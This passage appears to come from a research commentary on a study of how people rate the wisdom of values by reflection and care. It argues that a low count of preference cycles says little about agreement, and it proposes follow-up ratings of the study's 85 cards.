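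At a given level of reflection, people who seemed more caring generally got slightly lower wisdom ratings. Participants considered the scientist and the teacher about equally reflective and the teacher more caring, but rated the scientist wiser. More caring people were rated slightly wiser only among the most reflective, and the highest ratings went to people who seemed both reflective and caring. Whether a more caring value seems wiser may therefore depend on how reflective it is.

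Two dimensions can still yield a single order if everyone combines them in the same way. The study gives some reason to doubt that they do. The link between reflection and wisdom was positive in all eight regions, while the separate effect of care was negative in five and not significant in the other three, including North America. These results average over many people, so individuals within one country could differ more.

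Different weights would not necessarily show up as cycles, however. Suppose each rater scores a value as

w × reflection + (1 − w) × care

where the weight w varies between raters but everyone agrees on the reflection and care scores. For any two values, there is at most one weight at which the preference switches, so all the supporters of one value lie on one side of it. The rater with the middle weight is always on the majority's side. With an odd number of raters and no ties, the majority verdicts therefore reproduce that person's ranking exactly and can't form a cycle. A graph built from such verdicts would look perfectly orderly, even if half of the raters cared mostly about reflection and the other half mostly about care.

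Cycles become possible again if raters weigh three or more qualities, or if they focus on reflection when comparing one pair of values and on care when comparing the next. Finding so few cycles might therefore be evidence against some kinds of disagreement about wisdom, but not against this one.

Researchers could look for it by asking people to rate each of the 85 cards on the characteristics from the study. The everyday idea of wisdom, not only GPT-4's preferences, could explain why the few published examples of arrows mostly favour reflection. Discipline and curiosity are less clear, because controlling one's emotions and thinking in several ways belong to the same dimension.

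The ratings would show whether arrows generally point to the more reflective card, the more caring one, or both. With the individual votes, researchers could then estimate separately how much weight Republicans and Democrats, or religious and non-religious participants, give to each quality. Similar weights across groups would be much better evidence of a shared idea of wisdom than a low cycle count, if the weights predicted "wiser" judgments better than "kinder" or "more popular" ones.
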